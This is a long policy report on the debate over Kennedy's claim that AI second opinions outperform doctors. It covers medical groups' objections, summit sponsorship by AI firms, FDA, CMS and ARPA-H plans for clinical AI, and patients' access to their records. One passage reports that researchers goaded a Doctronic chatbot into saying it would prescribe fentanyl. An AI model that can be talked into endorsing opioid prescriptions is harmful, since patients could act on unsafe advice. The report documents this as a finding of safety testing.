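The argument about trust is less well supported. Defend Public Health made it more bluntly than the six organisations did, accusing Kennedy of telling people not to trust those who care for them and so making honest conversation harder. This predicts how patients will behave, but the available figures have more than one possible explanation. Few doctors in the AMA's survey said that most of their patients told them about using AI. Some patients may keep quiet because they trust the chatbot more than the doctor. Others may expect the doctor to disapprove, and public objections from doctors' organisations could make them even less likely to mention it.

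The six groups were careful not to sound opposed to AI. They wrote that it has "tremendous potential" to provide new tools and insights, that doctors have long embraced technologies that improve care, and that "pitting physicians against technology" doesn't help. The title uses "augmented intelligence," the term the AMA prefers for AI in medicine because it suggests software that adds to a doctor's abilities and leaves the doctor in charge.

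The American Medical Association (AMA) had taken this position before the summit. In August, Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA insists in a new framework that doctors remain central to patient care. An AMA press release makes the same point in its headline, "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor."

Doctors also have money at stake. In a report issued the week of the summit, the consulting firm McKinsey asserted that AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care, according to Landi. Most family doctors and pediatricians make much of their living from outpatient care, so a claim that doctors must stay central is partly about their jobs, though it could still be correct.

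Individual doctors are more divided than the joint statement might suggest. Those in the AMA's survey were split almost evenly over whether they wanted patients to use AI for second opinions. Defend Public Health cites a 2026 survey by Doximity, a professional network for doctors, in which more than 70% named the accuracy and reliability of AI's output as a hurdle to using it in clinical settings. But the passages Littrell quotes from the joint statement include no advice to stop asking chatbots about a diagnosis, so a patient could agree with all of them and still ask a chatbot, then take the answer to a doctor.

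### Four academics, four different complaints

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and cancer specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, made the harshest criticism of Kennedy. "He obviously doesn't understand how AI works," he told Perrone. Emanuel argued that a chatbot's answers are themselves medical expertise, so patients can't escape expertise by using one. "He wants AI to mimic what he says," Emanuel added. "But that's not what good AI is going to do."

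Emanuel's view of how good AI is is closer to Kennedy's than to the AMA's. Earlier in September, he and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla published a paper in the medical journal *JAMA* in which they argued that AI working alone is likely to beat doctors at the thinking parts of medicine. The AMA's chief executive criticised the paper.

Emanuel's objection is hard for Kennedy to answer because it rests on Kennedy's own praise of AI. If AI is better informed than any doctor in the country, its answers on vaccines deserve respect too, and Emanuel expects those answers to contradict Kennedy. Kennedy could reply that AI is excellent at reading a patient's file but repeats bad research on vaccines. But then it wouldn't correct the officials he had in mind when he spoke about masks and grandmothers.

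Robert Wachter, the San Francisco expert on medical technology, was friendlier, because he shares Kennedy's hope that AI will inform patients. "Democratization is good," he told Perrone, but to him it means "disseminating the best science we have," which mostly comes from experts. For example, a man might stop taking his cholesterol drug after reading something alarming about it. A chatbot could explain what the drug does, which side effects are common or rare, and why his doctor thinks the benefit is worth the risk. If he then started taking it again, he would be making his own, better-informed decision and also following his doctor's original advice.

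Emanuel and Wachter both assume that the chatbot draws on the mainstream literature. That is fairly accurate for OpenAI's and Anthropic's health products, but a chatbot's owner can restrict it to other material. Paul Offit, a vaccine scientist and professor of pediatrics at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, raised this problem in a Substack post about Kennedy, AI and medical experts. According to Defend Public Health, Offit complained that America.gov, the White House's chatbot, gives false and biased information about vaccines. He thinks AI can be a powerful source of accurate answers in the right hands, but "in the wrong hands, such as our current federal government leaders, it isn't."

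The design of America.gov makes Offit's complaint plausible. If a chatbot answers only from official government sources, and an official page about vaccines is misleading, its answer will probably be misleading too, however capable the underlying model is. But his description doesn't fit everything the service produces on health. When Gounder tested it on autism, vaccines and other subjects, some of the answers were right and some were wrong. Offit's example is still awkward for Kennedy, who had just promised that AI would protect Americans from officials demanding their trust, because anyone who uses America.gov to check what the government says about vaccines gets an answer drawn from the government's own sources.

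Glenn Cohen, the Harvard bioethics expert, also worries about who owns the software, but his concern is companies. He told Perrone that the remarks by Kennedy and other officials that week reflected a "techno-utopian" view of AI's benefits. His warning that market incentives may diverge from the public good applies even to a chatbot that is never wrong. If a company earned a fee whenever a user booked a scan through its app, its chatbot could very often write "You could consider a scan," which is seldom false, and users would end up with many scans they didn't need.

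A doctor who owns a scanner faces the same temptation, which is why federal law restricts how doctors refer Medicare patients to businesses they have a financial interest in. Cohen's point raises the question of what similar limits chatbot companies would face, but it gives patients little reason to avoid a second opinion from a company that earns nothing from the choice of treatment.

### The case for the remarks

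Critics get more space than defenders in both Perrone's report and Littrell's. That is poor evidence of how many people agreed with Kennedy, since reporters covering a backlash naturally call critics. There is a good case for much of what he said, and his critics made part of that case.

The six organisations describe a doctor who asks questions and understands the patient's circumstances, while Kennedy described one who has six minutes and hasn't read the file. Both kinds of visit happen, sometimes with the same doctor on the same day. A chatbot may add little for a patient who gets the first kind. For a patient who gets the second, it may be the only thing that has gone through the whole record, and it can at least help them bring a better question to the next appointment.

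Defend Public Health rejects most of the speech but acknowledges that primary care providers are in short supply, especially in rural areas, and that administrative work is burning doctors out. It replies that AI alone won't fix a health system's problems. That's true, but a patient with an appointment this week needs help now. Even if the government decided tomorrow to train many more doctors, the first of them would need at least seven years to finish medical school and residency.

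Other officials make the same argument about the country as a whole. Perrone reports that Mehmet Oz and others in the administration have promoted AI as an answer to rising medical costs, fraud, the shortage of doctors and the closing of rural hospitals. On this view, the doctors' organisations are protecting a standard of care that many Americans don't receive because they can't get an appointment. Kennedy's department defended the speech more mildly, saying that AI would help people make better decisions with their doctors.

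O'Connell (2026), in *HHS Secy. Kennedy Touts AI at the 2026 MAHA Summit*, covered the speech for the conservative site RedState the next day, under a headline in which Kennedy declares the age of "trust the experts" dead. According to the article's summary, Kennedy highlighted AI's role in ending that era, wording that treats the role as real.

AI second opinions have an understandable appeal to people who think officials misled the public during the pandemic. They want to ask about vaccines or masks without relying on people they no longer believe. A chatbot can help them without taking Kennedy's side. If it explains the studies behind a piece of advice and how uncertain they are, it gives sceptical readers more than an instruction to trust somebody.

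People with long, unexplained illnesses have a more personal reason to agree with Kennedy. Morgan Gleason's path into a clinical trial began when ChatGPT analyzed her records. Her success doesn't show how often chatbots lead patients to pursue the wrong diagnosis. But someone who has already seen many doctors, and has a specialist willing to check the answer, risks fairly little by asking a chatbot.

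The boldest support came from the industry. Millon and, by Kennedy's account, Altman both used the word "malpractice," and both work for a company that would gain many customers if every doctor had to consult AI. They know the products well, so their opinion has some value, but it carries less weight because their employer helped pay for the event.

### Who paid for the summit

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the sponsors. Perrone reports that more than a dozen other sponsors had business pending with the government, including makers of wearable fitness trackers, companies working on psychedelic drugs and the developer of an experimental cancer test. Many sponsors got a place on a panel. Sponsorships cost up to $300,000, though OpenAI and Anthropic may have paid less.

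The arrangement was public before the event. Goddard (2026), in *RFK Jr.’s Movement Now Has Corporate Sponsors*, quoted a September 20 Politico report that Walmart was also a sponsor, although it is a leading seller of the ultraprocessed foods the movement condemns. Politico reported that, in return for their sponsorship, the sponsors would attend a private dinner with the summit's speakers, including some HHS officials.

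Robert Malone told Perrone, "It was classic pay-to-play," a term that usually means companies give money for access to officials who can help them. Malone is a vaccine researcher who has questioned the safety of mRNA vaccines and recently served on a federal vaccine panel under Kennedy, so he is hard to dismiss as part of the medical establishment. He also complained that there was "no representation of people that have been at the core of MAHA," whether doctors, patients or patient advocates.

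Much of this fits the programme MAHA Center published. Scott Morris, a senior vice president at Walmart, was on a panel about food that Stefanie Spear, Kennedy's principal deputy chief of staff, was due to moderate. Matt Zorn, a senior lawyer at HHS, had a panel of three chief executives from companies developing psychedelic medicines. The programme lists several doctors as speakers, most of them as executives of insurers and health companies. It lists nobody as a patient or patient advocate.

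The charge fits the two AI panels less well, because the programme lists no government official on either. Annie Lamont, an investor, moderated one, and Omar Lateef, a hospital chief executive, moderated the other. Perrone reports that sponsors spoke on panels that included top health officials such as Oz, but the programme shows Oz alone with his interviewer. Times and panelists were subject to change, so the organisers may have rearranged some sessions on the day. Either way, companies could speak to officials at the dinner.

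Tony Lyons, a publisher who runs MAHA Center, MAHA PAC and several related groups, answered criticism of the sponsorships at a reception shortly before the event. He said the aim was to build "the biggest movement we can possibly build" and get things done. His argument has some merit, since activists who want supermarkets to sell different food will eventually have to talk to Walmart, and an event at the Waldorf Astoria needs funding.

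MAHA Center's other defence is the notice on its programme that it does not coordinate with any government entity on the summit's planning or sponsorship. If that is accurate, no official helped to sell sponsorships or choose sponsors. Malone's charge doesn't depend on such coordination, because a company can pay a nonprofit for a place at an event and meet the officials who accepted invitations to it. Lyons was scheduled to moderate the session on regulation, whose panelists included the acting head of the FDA.

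None of this shows that the AI companies bought Kennedy's opinion. He told senators in January 2025, months before the first MAHA Summit, that an AI nurse could diagnose as well as any doctor. The sponsorships explain who attended better than they explain his views. They are still a reason for public caution, because Kennedy praised a type of product at an event its makers helped fund, and his department decides how strictly to regulate such products.

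Complaints about who gets a voice in the movement also predate the AI sponsorships. Some supporters were dismayed by how few scientists attended the 2025 summit, according to Scientific American's *Psychedelics and Immortality Take Center Stage at MAHA Summit*. One was Diana Lutfi, founder of the MAHA-aligned Healing Science Policy Institute. She and her colleagues had organised thousands of scientists and clinicians to back Kennedy before his Senate confirmation, and she thought the movement needed them to outlast him. She said Kennedy and his inner circle regarded them "as all corrupt."

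Other activists oppose data centres, the warehouses of computers on which chatbots run. Moms Across America, whose founder, Zen Honeycutt, worked on Kennedy's presidential campaign, runs local and national campaigns against the centres' pollution, water use and electricity costs. If millions more people ask for AI second opinions, AI companies will need more computing power, although health questions are only one of its many uses. The group did not reply when Perrone asked for comment, and its view of second opinions is unclear from its campaigns, since a mother could be glad to check her child's prescription with a chatbot and still not want a data centre next to the school.

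## What has HHS done about AI in patient care, and do the remarks fit it?

Kennedy's department had been promoting AI in patient care for most of a year before the summit. It had published a strategy, relaxed some rules, asked the public for advice on others and begun to organise research. None of this requires doctors to consult AI or ranks a chatbot above a doctor. But the department's most ambitious project is software that would do part of a doctor's job without a doctor's approval, and in that respect HHS has gone further than Kennedy did on stage.

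### A strategy and a set of questions

HHS published its 20-page AI strategy on December 4, 2025. The strategy is mostly about the department's own work, according to Swenson. Its five pillars are a governance structure to manage risk, a shared set of AI tools for the department, encouragement for employees to use them, funding for standards on AI in research, and the use of AI in public health and patient care. Officials called the strategy a "first step" and wanted staff to adopt a "try-first" culture. The department counted 271 active or planned uses of AI in the 2024 financial year and expected 70% more in 2025, or about 460.

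One passage in the strategy is close to what Kennedy later told Vance. HHS wrote that its divisions were already promoting AI "to deliver personalized, context-aware health guidance to patients" by reading their medical records in real time. Kennedy also wanted AI to make sense of a patient's records, but he called the result a second opinion. HHS called it guidance, which could be as modest as reminding someone with diabetes that an eye test is due.

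Much of the early criticism was about privacy. HHS had already given the personal health data of Medicaid recipients to immigration enforcement, and some of Kennedy's supporters did not want the department helping technology companies get access to people's records. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Swenson that HHS promised stronger risk management without explaining how. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni liked the promises of risk assessment and transparency but doubted that the department would keep them under Kennedy.

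Later in December, HHS published a request for information, which asked how it could use regulation, payment and research to speed up the adoption of AI in clinical care. Anyone could answer, and HHS does not have to act on the replies. Officials discussed the replies in a public online briefing on June 25, 2026, and the transcript is HHS's *Accelerating the Adoption of Clinical AI* (2026).

Arman Sharma, from the secretary's office, said respondents wanted HHS agencies to coordinate. A company with a new tool may need the FDA's permission to sell it, a CMS decision on payment, and access to records under the health IT office's rules. Respondents also wanted practical help with adoption, because even a good tool has to fit into a clinic's working day, and better evaluation and benchmarks. Sharma said people trying to choose clinical products, patients as well as doctors, look to government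 for a signal of which ones are good, and that there was demand to "quantify what exactly good means" for AI.

Thomas Keane, the head of the health IT office, said the briefing would cover regulation and research, which left out payment. The omission is strange because his deputy, Mark Atalla, began with the cost of care. Atalla said Americans spent $5.3 trillion on health in 2024, or about $15,500 each. He expected AI to "augment our current care system in a deflationary way," meaning it would lower costs.

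Atalla's evidence was a study of coaching for people with prediabetes, whose blood sugar is high but not yet high enough for a diagnosis of diabetes. An AI-led programme was "not inferior" to one led by people, meaning its results were not worse by more than a margin the researchers had set in advance. Encouraging someone to walk more is very different from questioning a cancer diagnosis. Still, the study compared AI with people doing the same job, and Kennedy offered no such comparison at the summit.

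### What the FDA exempts, and where that leaves chatbots

The main rules in force are two guidance documents, on clinical decision support and "general wellness" products, that the FDA revised on January 6, 2026. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) reported in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the documents would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. The two lawyers pointed out that neither document specifically mentions AI, and they thought it unusual that the FDA had made changes of this size without asking for public comment.

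Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the 2016 exemption for clinical decision support. The last, as quoted by the law firm Covington (2026), is that a health professional must be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. For example, if a program recommends a blood thinner, the doctor can check its reasoning if it shows the guideline it followed and the test results it used, but not if it shows only a score of 87. The FDA's 2026 guidance replaced its 2022 version, which critics had complained added conditions Congress never wrote.

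The need for a professional's review rules out chatbots for patients, however well they explain their answers. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing digital health policies apply to software that counts as a device, including software for patients and caregivers.

The wellness guidance gives companies another way to avoid the FDA's device rules. According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), it describes which software functions are not devices and which low-risk devices fall under the FDA's "enforcement discretion," meaning the agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against them. An app that encourages better sleep is a typical wellness product. If its maker advertises that it detects sleep apnoea, a disease in which people repeatedly stop breathing at night, the app becomes much harder to defend as a wellness product. JD Supra's *(Don’t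 Fear) the Regulator* (2026) similarly warns companies that references to disease or functions that suggest clinical decision-making can lead to FDA oversight even when the product seems low-risk.

So the FDA has no single class for chatbots that advise patients, and the same chatbot could be classified differently depending on how the company describes it. If the company describes it as a source of general health information, it is probably not a device. If it is described as a coach for sleep and exercise, it is probably a wellness product. If the company says it can read a patient's biopsy report and tell them whether their oncologist chose the right drug, it looks very much like a device.

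Kennedy's praise is awkward for AI companies. If OpenAI advertised ChatGPT in his terms, as a source of second opinions "much better informed than any doctor," it would struggle to argue that the product only provides general information. Kennedy doesn't work for OpenAI, so his description doesn't establish what the company intends. But the FDA can consider spoken statements by a company's representatives when it decides what a product is for, and OpenAI's Felipe Millon told the same summit that it was malpractice not to get a second opinion from AI.

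MedTech Dive reported this autumn that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way." Chatbots run on generative AI, the kind that composes text or images, so patients who ask one to check a diagnosis are using a product that the FDA has not authorised for that purpose.

### The FDA's plans for generative AI

Rick Abramson, who runs the FDA's digital health centre, told the June briefing that the agency would release some ideas "in very short order." On August 18, six weeks before the summit, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. In its press release, the FDA (2026) linked the paper to the Trump administration's aim of getting new medical products to market faster, and warned that these devices may carry risks that older software does not.

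The FDA proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from supplying information (low risk) to acting by itself (high risk), and by what happens if somebody relies on a wrong answer, according to Covington's (2026) note on the paper. A chatbot that explains a term in a lab report is low on both measures, while one that changes a patient's insulin dose without asking anyone is high on both. AI second opinions are harder to place because they only supply information, but a patient who is wrongly told that chest pain is probably indigestion could stay at home and die.

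The FDA is also considering who will read the software's answers. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), software for patients may need tighter controls than software for clinicians, because people without medical training are less likely to recognise a mistake. The paper suggests evaluating these products by their competence. That makes sense for software that can answer almost any question, since nobody can test every answer in advance, just as no examiner can ask a medical student about every future patient.

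The paper contains 26 questions, some about AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that some of the ideas for controlling products after they go on sale may require new legal powers from Congress. Abramson had told the June briefing that clinical AI often behaves very differently once it is in use, so the monitoring that may need a new law is also some of the most useful.

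All of this is at an early stage. On the web page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency explains that the paper is for discussion only, is neither draft nor final guidance, and does not change policy. It took comments until October 19 and received hundreds, from patients, healthcare providers and device companies, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

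Businesses mostly want predictable rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), supports the two-dimensional approach but warns that calibrating it badly "in either direction" could delay useful tools or deter investors. It also wants the FDA to apply the framework only to software that is legally a device. That limit may matter more to companies that sell chatbots as sources of information than anything in the framework itself.

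On October 1, two days after Kennedy's speech, the FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 financial year, which ends next September. According to Taylor's *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (2026), the agency wants to finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers applications to sell them and how they are managed over the product's life, and to draft guidance on generative AI. These are goals rather than deadlines, and the FDA would still have to finalize the draft. At a conference in Boston on October 20, US and British regulators were still discussing how to design rules better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* (2026). Final guidance on generative AI, the technology Kennedy praised, could easily be more than a year away.

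### Payment, and the Utah programme

Clinical AI had become a top strategic priority for CMS by September 2026, according to Landi (2026), in *At CTA event, federal health officials outline AI ambitions*. CMS has described its goals in more detail than its planned purchases. Mehmet Oz said at an industry conference in March that officials were in talks to bring AI agents to "every beneficiary" by the end of the year (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Inside the Trump-backed push to bring AI doctors into American medicine*). Medicare alone has about 69 million beneficiaries. In October, Perrone reported that Medicare officials had been in discussions with several medical chatbot companies, which is far short of providing an agent to every beneficiary.

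HHS is further along with a payment programme called ACCESS, which CMS announced in December 2025 and scheduled to begin in July 2026. It pays healthcare organisations to manage long-term conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes with the help of technology, and they earn the full amount only if enough patients meet health targets. Through a related programme called TEMPO, the FDA can let selected companies supply devices for this care without the usual permission while they collect data. The Philadelphia Inquirer seems to describe these two programmes when it reports that Medicaid can pay for AI-powered wellness apps for the first time and that the FDA has a fast track for digital health products, though ACCESS belongs to Medicare rather than Medicaid.

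A clinic in ACCESS could use a chatbot to ask patients about side effects or remind them to take their pills. CMS doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot is better informed than a doctor, because it can base payment on whether patients' blood pressure came down. But an AI second opinion would be hard to pay for in this way. If a woman has another biopsy on a chatbot's advice and the result is normal, no health target shows whether the advice was good.

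Doctronic, one of the companies talking to Medicare, has partnered with Utah on a programme in which a chatbot decides whether to renew prescriptions when patients ask for refills. When The Philadelphia Inquirer described the programme, it was three months old and people were still overseeing the chatbot's decisions, but there were plans to make it fully autonomous. Federal officials have backed the programme, but it is a state programme and not HHS policy for the whole country.

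Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the AI refill programme, telling regulators that "there is a reason prescription refills require physician authorization." A refill can become unsafe even though a doctor has already chosen the drug. A man might take the same pill safely for years until his kidneys begin to fail and the usual dose becomes too high. If nobody has tested his kidneys lately, his refill request will look just like the previous one.

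Researchers goaded a Doctronic chatbot, separate from the one in the refill programme, into saying that it would prescribe fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of the company, said the system blocks requests for opioids, so no prescription resulted. This is better evidence of how easily people can talk a chatbot into things than of how well the refill programme works. Robert Wachter, the San Francisco expert who half agreed with Kennedy, thinks studies like Utah's will produce valuable data on which tasks AI can safely take over. He also expects that some people will be hurt, and probably killed, when AI is trusted more than it should be.

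Other states may copy Utah. The Cicero Institute, a think tank, is promoting a bill that would let them set up similar pilots. Joe Lonsdale, the investor behind the institute, is also a main funder of Certuma, a company that wants to sell the first independent AI physician approved by the FDA.

### A heart doctor on the phone

HHS's boldest plan is a research programme called ADVOCATE, run by ARPA-H, the department's agency for high-risk research. It aims to develop an AI agent for people with heart failure, whose hearts pump too weakly to meet the body's needs. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the administration plans more than $50 million in research awards for the programme, with support from several universities and from companies that include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Doctronic and Certuma.

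Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs ADVOCATE, told the June briefing that the agent should "do everything a clinician can over the phone." It would book appointments, give advice on diet, diagnose, decide how urgent a problem is, change medications and prescribe new ones. It would draw on the patient's electronic record and on data from wearable devices. For example, a patient might report swollen ankles while her scale shows that she has gained two kilograms in three days, both signs of fluid buildup. The ADVOCATE agent could raise the dose of her water pill itself, whereas an ordinary chatbot would tell her to call her doctor.

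Warraich based his argument on the scarcity of care, as Kennedy did when he talked about Wyoming. Research by Warraich's team found that nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist, and he said that even patients who have one often get poor care. He wants ADVOCATE to be a template for work on other long-term diseases.

The programme has two further parts. One funds separate teams to build software that helps people supervise the agents after hospitals start using them. The other recruits health systems to help develop the technology and then test it in randomised trials, where chance decides which patients get the agent. If those patients do better, the agent is the likely reason. When HHS published Warraich's presentation in June, the programme was recruiting and funding teams and had no agent ready for patients.

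A smaller HHS agency, the Administration for Community Living, is running a prize competition for AI tools that help people care for relatives at home. Kelly Cronin, its deputy administrator, said these should "supplement, not replace, human connection." The judges also want a person to remain accountable, and they mark down entries that replace people. The agency behind ADVOCATE, by contrast, is paying for software that can act without a clinician. The two programs' tools do different jobs, but the contrast shows how much freedom each agency has under "clinical AI" policy.

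### Does the speech match the policy?

The policy supports parts of the speech, but little in it supports the claim that AI is better informed than any doctor. Most officials at the June briefing described AI as an addition to existing care. Keane, a radiologist, described reading brain scans for signs of a stroke. The software showed him where the trouble might be, he found a clot in a vessel one or two millimetres wide, and other doctors removed it. He praised AI as warmly as Kennedy did, but in his example the doctor still makes the diagnosis, and the software helps him do it better. The FDA's exemption for decision support is designed for doctors who can review the software's reasoning and reject it.

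ADVOCATE is different, and so are some discussions inside the administration. Amy Gleason, Kennedy's adviser on AI, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that officials were working on a way to regulate independent AI doctors. She compared the change to the decades-long move of self-driving cars from test tracks to city streets. Such an AI doctor would have more power than the second opinion Kennedy recommended, which a patient can ignore and a doctor can overrule. Nobody at the briefing claimed that AI should already have that power. Warraich has compared today's systems to medical students who are ready to graduate when "we don't have a residency program" to train them, while Kennedy was already ranking the systems above the consultants.

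Kennedy spoke as if clinical AI had already been evaluated, which is the main problem with the speech's timing. Three months earlier, Sharma had publicly agreed with respondents who told HHS they needed better ways to evaluate it. ARPA-H plans to run randomised trials before it asks anyone to rely on its agent, and the FDA is still asking the public how it should assess generative AI.

Kennedy could fairly answer that a second opinion needs less proof than a machine that prescribes. If a patient takes a chatbot's wrong answer to a doctor, the doctor may catch the mistake. The FDA's proposed framework partly supports him, because it treats supplying information as less risky than acting. It supports him less when the disease is serious, and less still when the patient no longer trusts the doctor.

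His department has not always put evaluation first either. Oz set an end-of-2026 target for AI agents before ADVOCATE had produced any results. Jim O'Neill and Makary, then the deputy secretary and the FDA commissioner, promised "piloting before deploying" in a Washington Examiner op-ed, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They also rejected a Biden-era idea for testing medical AI in independent "assurance labs." They objected that the likely candidate for the work, the Coalition for Health AI, was backed by large technology companies and hospital systems, which could use it to hold back smaller rivals. That worry was reasonable, but if private labs shouldn't do the testing, the government has to, and the June respondents were still asking it to do so.

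Kennedy's speech fits HHS policy best in its focus on patients as users of AI. When Keane listed the technology's uses, he said that "most importantly" it was helping patients understand and take control of their own health. The 2025 strategy also promised AI guidance for patients. Sharma linked this to records, saying that people have little use for AI if they can't get basic information about their own health. The department already aimed to give patients the means to ask questions before Kennedy spoke at the summit.

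Kennedy wants patients to have AI because they can't always tell when a doctor is wrong. But the FDA's rules are easiest on software for health professionals, and the August paper suggests being stricter when the user is a patient. The FDA is more cautious because patients can't always spot the software's mistakes either. Both reasons are true. A patient who needs help judging the doctor's advice probably needs help judging the chatbot's too, and the most obvious person to ask is a doctor.

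### What the doctors' association proposed instead

The American Medical Association (AMA) sent the FDA proposals in October 2026. In *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, the AMA called for oversight that depends on risk, protects patients and still supports responsible innovation in medical devices. In principle, this is very similar to what the FDA wants. Abramson had said at the June briefing that regulation should be "proportionate to risk." The Chamber of Commerce also likes the FDA's risk framework.

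The differences appear when AI acts for itself. The AMA also published a framework on AI agents that month, whose main idea is that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, reported that the framework has four questions to guide decisions on liability and licensing. Kennedy gave AI a kind of authority based on its knowledge, but under the AMA's principle, knowledge wouldn't be enough. A company would have to show that its agent does a particular job well, such as adjusting heart failure drugs, before the agent could do it for patients.

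If ADVOCATE's agent did as well as cardiologists in large randomised trials, it could earn some authority by the AMA's own standard. But the association also wants doctors to stay in charge. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) reports that its delegates adopted policies on transparency, audits and physician oversight in June, and that its chief executive, John Whyte, said AI "cannot replace physician judgment." The AMA will eventually have to choose between always requiring a doctor to supervise and letting an agent act alone on some tasks if the evidence is good enough.

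Other groups of healthcare providers wanted the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best placed to evaluate what they build (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors would benefit from such a rule, but it is still sensible for faults they can't see, such as an update that makes a model worse at reading kidney results. It would also give companies a strong reason to test their products for those faults before selling them.

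All these proposals are about medical devices, which limits what they could do about AI second opinions. A patient who asks an ordinary chatbot whether her doctor is right is using a product its maker offers as a source of information. Unless the FDA decides that such a product is a device, even strict device rules might not affect her conversation with it.

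## Could a patient put a whole medical record into an AI?

In late 2026 many American patients can put much of their medical record into a chatbot, but few can put in all of it. Kennedy was right that software can now take in a thousand pages of text. It is harder to gather the pages and to make sure the software picks out the one that matters.

### Getting a copy

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main federal law on health privacy, gives patients a legal right to inspect and copy most of their records. Under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *§164.524 Access of individuals to protected health information* (2026), the right applies to health information in a patient's "designated record set" for as long as a provider keeps it. The set includes whatever the provider uses to make decisions about the patient, including notes, test results, scans and bills.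 The right doesn't cover notes a psychotherapist keeps separately or material compiled for a court case.

Melanie Fontes Rainer, who then ran HHS's civil rights office, said patients should get their records "in most cases, within 30 days," according to HealthITSecurity's *Exploring the HIPAA Privacy Rule’s Right of Access Provisions*. That is too long for a patient whose operation is next week. When she said this, her office had resolved 41 cases against providers since 2019, which isn't many for a country with so many clinics.

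The ban on information blocking helps patients get their records faster because it covers unreasonable delay as well as refusal. Regulators can fine a software company up to $1 million per violation. Developers could also lose their certification, according to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*. Losing certification could hurt a developer more than a fine, because hospitals that don't use certified software risk Medicare payment cuts.

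A patient can also tell a hospital to send the record straight to an app. The hospital generally has to do it even if it worries about the app's security, as JD Supra explained when HHS issued guidance in 2019. A federal court narrowed this right in *Ciox Health v. Azar* in 2020, and the right to have records sent to someone else now covers only electronic health records. HHS's *The access right, health apps, & APIs* now opens with a warning that the guidance holds only where it agrees with the court's order. A patient whose doctor has a paper chart can still demand a copy, but has to scan and upload it.

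### From the hospital to the phone

Apps collect records through a standard interface called FHIR, which gives health data a shared format. A hospital's software sends a potassium result, for instance, as a number with a unit, a date and a standard code, so an app can chart results from different hospitals together. Certified record software has had to offer this interface to patients' apps since the end of 2022. But the interface is built around a core list of data that is much shorter than the designated record set, so an app that shows a hospital as connected may still be missing a good part of the patient's file.

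Passwords have been another obstacle, because someone who has been to five clinics may have five patient portals. In July 2025 CMS began a voluntary programme meant to fix this, the Health Technology Ecosystem. Under CMS's *Interoperability Framework*, patients prove who they are once, with something like a digital driving licence and a passkey. Every organisation on the network should then return the patient's records, without the patient having to list the clinics or remember a login for each.

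Four of the framework's criteria took effect on July 4, 2026, according to Physicians Practice's *7 ways to get your practice ready* (2026). Networks must now offer data through FHIR, return chart notes and scanned documents as attachments, send notifications of appointments and visits, and run a "record locator" that finds which places hold a patient's records.

"Have to" is a little strong, since no law compels anyone to take part. CMS's *Health Technology Ecosystem* calls the effort "a movement, not a mandate." In April CMS (2026) said that more than 700 organisations had pledged support, and it presented tools from more than 50 companies. Networks vouch for their own compliance and agree to a review if somebody suspects they are falling short. Some are still working towards CMS's requirements. eHealth Exchange's *Taking It One Step at a Time* describes a large exchange that was doing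 so while demonstrating patient access with one kidney-care company, DaVita.

The programme overlaps with TEFCA, the national exchange network that the health IT office oversees. Every network that qualifies for TEFCA has also pledged to join the CMS programme, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *TEFCA vs. CMS-aligned networks for interoperability*. Olsen (2026) reported in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* that the office awarded a new contract in June to police TEFCA's data-sharing rules because traffic had grown so fast.

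Patients can send their records this way to OpenAI's and Anthropic's health chatbots, and other companies are adding similar services. Athenahealth, which makes records software for clinics, has linked its system to Claude so that patients can ask about their lab results, medications and medical history, according to TechTarget. In November the insurer Oscar Health announced that it would use TEFCA to bring members' records into its app on their first day and supply them to an AI assistant called Oswell (Pennic, 2026, *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access to Bring Medical Records*).

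CMS also runs a Medicare App Library, with a category for conversational AI assistants. CMS's *Health Tech Ecosystem Categories* describes the assistants' purpose in nearly the same words as HHS's 2025 AI strategy. CMS asks that they label AI-generated answers and send users to a health professional when needed. *AI tech industry lobbying Trump health officials in a government-run chat room* (Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir, 2026) reports that the library listed only two dozen commercial apps in October.

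### What still doesn't arrive

Scanned pages are the most common problem. Under the July criteria, a network returns a faxed lab report as a PDF or a picture, which the chatbot then has to read. Current models read clean print well, but they do less well with a repeatedly copied fax that has a doctor's handwriting in the margin.

Medical images mostly don't travel this way. In July, CMS added diagnostic imaging to the programme as a working group called "Ditch the Disk," named after the CDs on which hospitals still give patients their scans. A chatbot will usually get the radiologist's report but not the scan. If the radiologist overlooked a small tumour, it won't be in the report, and a chatbot that has only the report can't find it.

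Some clinics haven't connected. Suppose a cardiologist at one of them took a woman off a blood thinner in March. The hospital's record still lists the drug, so the chatbot warns her against taking ibuprofen with it. She can easily correct that mistake because she knows what she takes. A missing test result that she had never understood would be harder to correct. Insurance claims can help a bit. CMS wants patients to be able to fetch those too, and a bill from the cardiologist at least shows that there was a visit whose notes are missing.

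### A thousand pages, six minutes

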